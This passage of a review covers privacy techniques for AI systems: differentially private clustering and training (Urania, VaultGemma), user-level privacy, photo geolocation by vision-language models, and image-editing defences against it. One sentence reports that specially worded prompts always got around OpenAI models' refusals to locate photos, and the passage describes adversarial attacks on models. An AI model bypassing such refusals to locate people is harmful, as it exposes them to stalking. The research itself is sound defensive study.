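| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| No noise | No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |

Urania produced only about 300 clusters at its strictest privacy setting, compared with 3,700 at its loosest, because the noisy clustering method found fewer usable centres. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared. If they were mostly rare ones, Urania misses rare topics much as PrivTrace, whose noise hides rare trips, misses those.

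The summaries that remained were no worse. A language model asked to choose between the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But both systems scored low, averaging below 1.4 when a model rated their summaries from 1 to 5.

Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyses the prompts people gave a model to make or edit images. The paper states that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. However, the formal guarantee limits only the effect of any one conversation, so a sensitive word that thousands of people use can still be among the most common.

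*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found in laboratory tests with invented medical chats that a determined attacker could sometimes learn a patient's illness from a copy of Clio. Urania resisted the attack much better at ε = 25, but less well at ε = 50. Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. The release of the clusters has weakened that argument.

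Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If the teacher asks about her diet in 50 conversations, her total privacy loss can reach ε = 250, even at the strictest setting in the table. Liu and colleagues leave protecting everything a user writes as an open problem.

### VaultGemma

A company that wants to train a language model on its text, rather than publish statistics about it, can use DP-SGD, which limits each training example's influence on the model and adds noise. This works for text as it does for location traces. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, at the time the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Many developers use private training only when they adapt an existing model to new data, which doesn't protect text the model has already memorised.

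VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 750 English words, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we ignore δ, which is tiny, an attacker who is 50% sure that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure. Google averaged about 518,000 sequences in each update so that the noise would matter less, just as it matters less in a large count than in a small one.

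The guarantee covers individual sequences rather than whole documents. Google's program split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a one-page letter that appears seven times, the limit rises to ε = 14, a factor of 1.2 million.

To test for memorisation, the researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact copies and near-copies that differed by up to 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. This test would miss a private fact that the model had learned and could state in other words. The formal guarantee covers such a fact if it appears in only one sequence.

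The cost in ability was large.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy does not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and data of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model that was trained on the same mixture of text but has twice as many parameters. The researchers asked the models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia, which supported 50.3% of Gemma 2's claims and 39.5% of VaultGemma's.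 OpenAI's GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though it was trained before Wikipedia's articles on these topics existed and VaultGemma had probably seen them.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts. At ε = 30 it learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. Those thresholds come from a tiny dataset and do not apply to VaultGemma, which learned many common facts at ε = 2. They still illustrate why private training suits grammar and general knowledge better than rare facts, such as a hospital's unusual cases. The privately trained models also tended to fill the gaps with false statements, which is dangerous in medicine.

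No larger open model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of such a model. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has internally used private fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, on larger models with several billion parameters.

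### Ana's diary and Ana's message

Suppose Ana posts a diary page online that mentions she is on dialysis, and the page enters VaultGemma's training data once, within a single sequence. Anyone who questions the model will get much the same answers as from a model trained without that page, so they can learn little about whether the page was in the training data or what it said.

A year later, Ana pastes a message into a chatbot built on a model trained with differential privacy and asks for a friendlier wording: "Can't do Tuesday, I'm always wiped out after my four hours. And no bananas or tomatoes for me, please." A capable model can infer that she is probably a dialysis patient. It learned what those details mean from medical pages and other patients' posts, which differential privacy allows. The ε of the training data doesn't apply to her message, because the message was never in that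 data. VaultGemma itself might be too weak to make the connection, but the guarantee wouldn't be what protected her, and a more capable model with the same guarantee would expose her more.

The diary has weaker protection if Ana publishes all of it. Its 75,000 words fill about 100 sequences, which raises her total limit to ε = 200. In the blog post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model can generally supply a fact that many training sequences contain. They recommend protecting all of a user's text together wherever the developer knows which text belongs to whom.

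### Training that protects a whole user

For years, researchers have known how to train language models with differential privacy. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) applied the guarantee to all of a user's text together, rather than to each entry separately, because someone may type the same sensitive phrase several times.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods for user-level differential privacy on Enron emails. Half of the senders had written at most two of the training records each, but one had written 5,049. The first method keeps at most k records per sender and adds enough noise to mask the influence of all k. The second combines each sender's records into one gradient before clipping it, so a prolific sender can have no more influence than anyone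 else.

The two methods performed about equally well. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best result was 19.5 without privacy, 28.2 with ε = 8 for everything a sender wrote, and 34.0 with ε = 1. The model had only 125 million parameters.

As with trip counts, the cap on records per sender can be too low or too high. At ε = 1, the first method did better with a cap of five than with two or ten.

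### Who owns a text

A cap per person works only if the developer knows which person each text counts toward. A phone's location trace usually belongs to one person, but an email has a sender and recipients, and may be about someone else.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply, which mentions the divorce. Deleting their whole conversation still leaves one in which Bob tells Charlie. A rule based on who typed the words therefore can't cover everything that reveals Alice's secret.

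*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) solves part of this problem by assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients. Under its definition, training must be nearly as likely to produce the same model if the text of every email that one person sent or received were completely different. If a colleague writes to Bob, "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well", the email now counts as Bob's data too.

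The cap on emails per person is harder to apply when each email counts towards several people's limits. In the paper's example of five emails among four people, a limit of two per person means that at most three emails can be used. Finding the largest permitted selection is computationally hard in general, but a simple method that adds emails one at a time usually did about as well as more elaborate ones. This method favours emails with few recipients, so the model is trained on less of how people write to groups. The privacy definition protects only what the emails contain, not who wrote to whom.

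It still leaves out people who are neither sender nor recipient. If Ana's sister emails a friend that Ana has started dialysis, the email counts towards the sister's and the friend's limits but not Ana's. If ten relatives each send one such email, the limit on what the model can reveal about Ana's illness is ten times the budget for a single email. A program could look for emails about Ana by searching for her name, but it would miss those that only call her "my sister" or "poor thing".

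Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly meant for the public. That would exclude private messages and so avoid much of this problem. But it would not help Ana if her sister announced the news on a public fundraising page.

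## Hide the location in photos and limit what models answer

The schoolteacher's photos can reveal where she is even if she never writes about it. Phones often store coordinates in the photo file, and major platforms have begun to delete them by default. But the picture still shows street signs, shopfronts, plants and buildings. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can often work out the location from these details.

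### How accurately models locate photos

*Nowhere to Hide?* (February 2026) is a report by the campaign group Privacy International, which worked with three universities on a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. The report's accuracy figure comes from *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers 25 models. The models reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts but did poorly on generic street views.

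Later models can be precise. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of the photos within 1 km of the true location and 58% within 25 km, for less than 20 cents per photo. The researchers had the model list the clues first, then narrow its answer from country to street using web searches. This method helped most with precise locations. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17% of photos within 1 km using the method, compared with 8% when simply asked for the location.

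For the photos that Gemini placed within 1 km, it relied heavily on small details such as signs, which appeared in its reasoning for 69% of them. For photos it could place only roughly, it relied more on climate and plants, which appeared in its reasoning in 75% of cases. Someone who wants to hide a street may therefore need to change only a small part of the picture, but hiding the country is harder.

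Accuracy also depends heavily on the photos. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on photos from four public collections, excluding photos dominated by a world-famous landmark. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the right city for 51.3% of the photos overall, ranging from 31% in one collection to 82% in another. Newer models have since appeared, so current accuracy is probably higher.

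### Small pixel changes

One defence changes the pixels slightly, in the hope that a model will misread the photo but people won't notice. The program can't see inside a commercial model, so it uses open image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. If φ(I) is the vector for photo I, the program looks for pixel changes δ that make

cos(φ(I + δ), φ(I))

as small as possible, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a low value means that the encoder treats the altered photo as a different scene. The defence works only if the commercial model is misled in the same way.

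Wu and colleagues compared two methods of this kind, GeoShield and M-Attack, with their own system, GeoCloak, which mainly edits visible clues. GeoShield concentrates the changes on parts of the photo that reveal the location, while M-Attack makes the photo's vector resemble that of a photo from somewhere else. The table shows how often attackers named the right city, and how two people rated the quality of 100 protected photos without knowing which method had produced them.

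| Protection | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of 11 attackers | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 41.2% | – |
| M-Attack | 37.3% | 24.5% | 2.63 |
| GeoShield | 33.2% | 19.7% | 2.53 |
| GeoCloak | 13.8% | 9.9% | 4.43 |

The 11 attackers were five commercial models, each prompted in two ways, and GeoVista, a small open model trained to locate photos. Against the strongest attacker, the pixel methods left a third or more of the photos exposed. They also damaged the pictures, sometimes adding floating text or disembodied heads.

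Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, try to avoid this damage by making the changes inside a diffusion model. As the model rebuilds the photo from a noisy, compressed version, their program alters that version to disrupt the features GeoCLIP uses to find the location. GeoCLIP is a model trained to match photos with coordinates. The altered photo can differ from the original in textures and shapes as well as in individual pixels.

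The researchers tested this on five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and reduced the share of photos placed within 1 km of their true location to below 5%. Hiding the region or country often meant repainting visible clues as well, an optional step that reduced country-level accuracy to 20%. GeoCLIP may be a weak guide to what an attacker can see, because it probably misses clues that stronger models use. On one of Wu and colleagues' collections, it named the right city for 12% of photos, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

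### Editing the clues

GeoCloak is based on the observation that the most revealing object in a photo is often one people barely notice, such as a small floor sign in Khmer script. It works much like adversarial anonymisation of text, using a model as a test attacker.

1. The user supplies the photo and its true location. A model lists the clues and guesses where the photo was taken.
2. Another model picks a clue that is small but revealing and plans an edit. It can replace text, swap or erase an object, add a misleading object, or change the style of the background. If a clue is too large to edit, it can add pixel changes.
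3. The program undoes the edit if the main objects have changed or the picture as a whole has changed too much.
4. The first model guesses again. The process stops when it names the wrong country, or after 20 rounds.

In one example, the program twice failed to alter a shop sign acceptably, then replaced a Moroccan-style sofa, which changed the guess from Morocco to Algeria. The median photo took 8.3 minutes and cost $0.32. Most of the protection came from editing. On one collection, the attackers' average accuracy fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with edits alone, to 15.4% with pixel changes alone, and to 4.0% with both.

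As with rewriting text, the user has to trust whoever runs the models, and the user also has to tell them the photo's true location. A version that uses only open models, which someone could run privately, still reduced accuracy on that collection to 7.4%.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, and found that it was weaker against them but still helped. Telling the five commercial models that some clues might be false raised their average accuracy on protected photos from 11.1% to 15.9%. Training a smaller model on protected photos with known locations raised its accuracy from 6.4% to 11.3%, less than half of the 24.5% it achieved on unprotected photos.

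Editing has a less clear advantage over pixel changes in tests of another system also called *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which generates three edits of one clue and keeps the one that moves a model's guess furthest. The study compared it on eight models with a variant of M-Attack, which changes pixels. Editing hid the country better on all eight, but pixel changes hid the city slightly better on five of the six models with comparable results. GPT-5's accuracy for the city fell from 32% to 8.8% with pixel changes and 9.5% with editing. Its accuracy for the country fell from 99% to 92% with pixel changes and 83% with editing. The two studies' results may differ because Wu and colleagues' system can keep editing until its test attacker fails.

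### Moving the photo to a false location

Removing a clue from a photo often fails to hide the location because the model can use other clues. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model identified a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, from a jeweller's shopfront and its surroundings. It gave the same answer after they removed the shopfront. When they added a plaque naming the Cuban writer José Martí instead, it answered Coral Gables, Florida.

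Shi and colleagues built GeoShift, a defence that exploits this weakness in models that reason step by step. It identifies features to keep, such as climate, terrain and building density, and chooses a false location that shares them. It then edits about three details per photo to point to that location. In one case, it made a sailing ship in San Diego appear to be in Sydney by changing the ship's name, two pieces of text and the flag, and adding a faint watermark with a false place and date. *GeoEdit* (2026) describes another editing method that targets the model's chain of reasoning.

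The table shows how often GPT-5-mini located Shi and colleagues' photos after different kinds of protection.

| Protection | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 48% |
| Removing clues | 11% | 44% |
| Adding only a faint false watermark | 16% | 44% |
| Asking an image model to make the photo look like the false location | 10% | 34% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9% |

GeoShift reduced the share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash located within 1 km from 26% to 4%, and increased the median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting each photo took 36 seconds and cost about six cents. But an attacker who asks for three possible locations instead of one does much better. At least one of GPT-5-mini's three guesses was within 25 km for 27% of the protected photos. In 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the attacking model had detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones.

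These edits may look natural, but they make the photo inaccurate. That hardly matters in a picture of friends at a café, but it could deceive people who have good reason to rely on a news photo or an advertisement for a flat.

### Why none of these defences is a guarantee

Limiting how much a photo may change does not limit how much an attacker can learn from it. None of the photo defences offers a limit like geo-indistinguishability's, which holds even against future models. A new model may recognise a roofline or a type of paving that today's models do not.

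Shi and colleagues expect pixel changes to become outdated quickly because they depend on the weaknesses of particular models. Edits should last longer because they change the evidence in the photo. Wu and colleagues' results offer a little support for this, since edits planned with Gemini 2.5 Pro also worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But nobody can yet test edits against the models of 2030, when the photo may still be online.

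Posting several photos also weakens the protection. Suppose the teacher posts ten protected photos from her city, and each has a 13.8% chance of revealing it. If the chances are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one photo will reveal the city. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer, but this is easier if the wrong answers are scattered around the world. Shi and colleagues suggest moving all photos from one place to the same false location so that the wrong answers agree, but they have not tested this.

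### Limiting the precision of the answer

A company that runs a model can restrict what the model says about a photo without changing the photo itself. The model might name the country but not the street, much as a phone can give an app only an approximate position. Mendes and colleagues described this idea in 2024, with a limit that the operator could set at the country, city or another level.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* that the limit should depend on the photo instead of being the same for all. Someone who photographs a famous tower probably doesn't mind people knowing where it is, but naming the site of a protest could endanger the people in the photo. The researchers collected 1,200 photos, and trained annotators decided whether a model should give the exact location, only the city or country,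 or nothing useful. The annotation guidelines called for no answer in several situations, including photos of children or politically sensitive events. The annotators agreed well on a sample of 200 photos.

The researchers then asked 14 models where the photos were taken. The best, OpenAI's o3, answered at the right level for 49.7% of them, compared with 33.3% for choosing among the three levels at random. GPT-5 was too precise 47.6% of the time.

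Models fail partly because they don't apply judgments they can make. GPT-5 chose the right level of detail for 64.7% of the photos when given the guidelines and asked which level was appropriate, but answered at the right level for only 45.3% when simply asked for the location. Several open models did better when simply asked for the location, so this doesn't explain every failure.

In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found traces of the same gap inside four small open models. Before a model writes its answer, its internal activity contains information about the appropriate level of detail. A simple formula applied to that activity picked the right level for 54% to 59% of photos, compared with 28% to 47% for the models' own answers. The researchers used this information to steer each model towards less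 or more detail as it wrote. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, one of the four models.

| Method | Right level | Too precise | Not precise enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Privacy policy added to the prompt | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Further training | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Written instructions barely helped. Further training prevented most of the overly precise answers but more than doubled the share of answers that were too vague. Even after steering, nearly a third of the answers revealed too much.

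### What providers enforce

Leading providers' models already refuse some requests to locate photos. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's models sometimes refuse, but that specially worded prompts got around the refusals every time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, o3's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 38.1% with a more elaborate method of questioning, largely because it refused more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city for about half of the photos when simply asked. These results suggest that models refuse occasionally but don't consistently limit how precisely they answer. However, researchers usually reach the models through programming interfaces, and consumer apps may have stricter rules.

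Rules for app developers have gaps too. Radway and colleagues, who studied what models infer from data on people's phones, found that Apple's rules for its on-device model do not explicitly ban using it to extract sensitive personal information. Google's rules forbid handling personal data without legally required consent, but an app may already have the user's permission to read their photos.

A limit on answers affects only the models that apply it. GeoVista, which its developers built from an open model with 7 billion parameters, named the right city for 35.2% of Wu and colleagues' photos. Anyone who runs a model like this on their own computer can ignore every provider's policy. GeoSeer, a commercial tool for locating photos, scored 30.7% on one collection, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. These limits can still stop a casual user from finding a stranger's street by accident, and they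 make abuse more work for people who depend on the large chatbots, but they do little against a determined stalker. When a phone shares only a coarse position, the app never receives the exact coordinates, whereas a photo still contains all its clues when a model refuses to locate it.

### What an app can infer from other data

Hiding the location also leaves everything else on a phone exposed. Radway and colleagues' app, Priva-See, used contacts, calendars and photos as well as the current position. It chose photos likely to be revealing, including screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". It also looked for coordinates in the photo files and treated the most common ones as the person's probable home. Access to photos can therefore reveal an address without access to the phone's location.

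The model also gave reasons for each conclusion, and the researchers compared accuracy by the data it cited. The table shows the four most accurate sources. Accuracy across all conclusions was 48.8%.

| Data mentioned in the reasons | Conclusions rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Telephone area codes | 62.3% |
| Calendar entries and reminders | 59.3% |
| Contacts | 53.9% |
| Screenshots | 52.9% |

Location was the most commonly mentioned source, at 36.3%, but it isn't one of these four. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions were about places, 17.4% were about finances and 11.3% were about relationships, but there is no separate accuracy figure for any type.

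Some of the most sensitive conclusions did not depend on location data. A calendar entry marking two months on a medicine revealed a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A contact at a rheumatology centre suggested arthritis, and a photo of an insurance card showed the policy number. If the teacher turned off location access but left "dialysis, 16:00" in her calendar, an app with permission to read the calendar could still learn about her illness.

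The study does not measure how much hiding only her location would protect her, because the researchers never ran the app on the same people without their locations. The reasons a model gives may also differ from what led to its answer. Radway and colleagues consider their results a lower limit, since they used open models, limited computing power and only ten photos per person. A company with a whole photo library and a stronger model could probably infer more.

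Relatives and friends who have not given the app permission to read anything are also exposed. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions were about the user "or someone close" to them.
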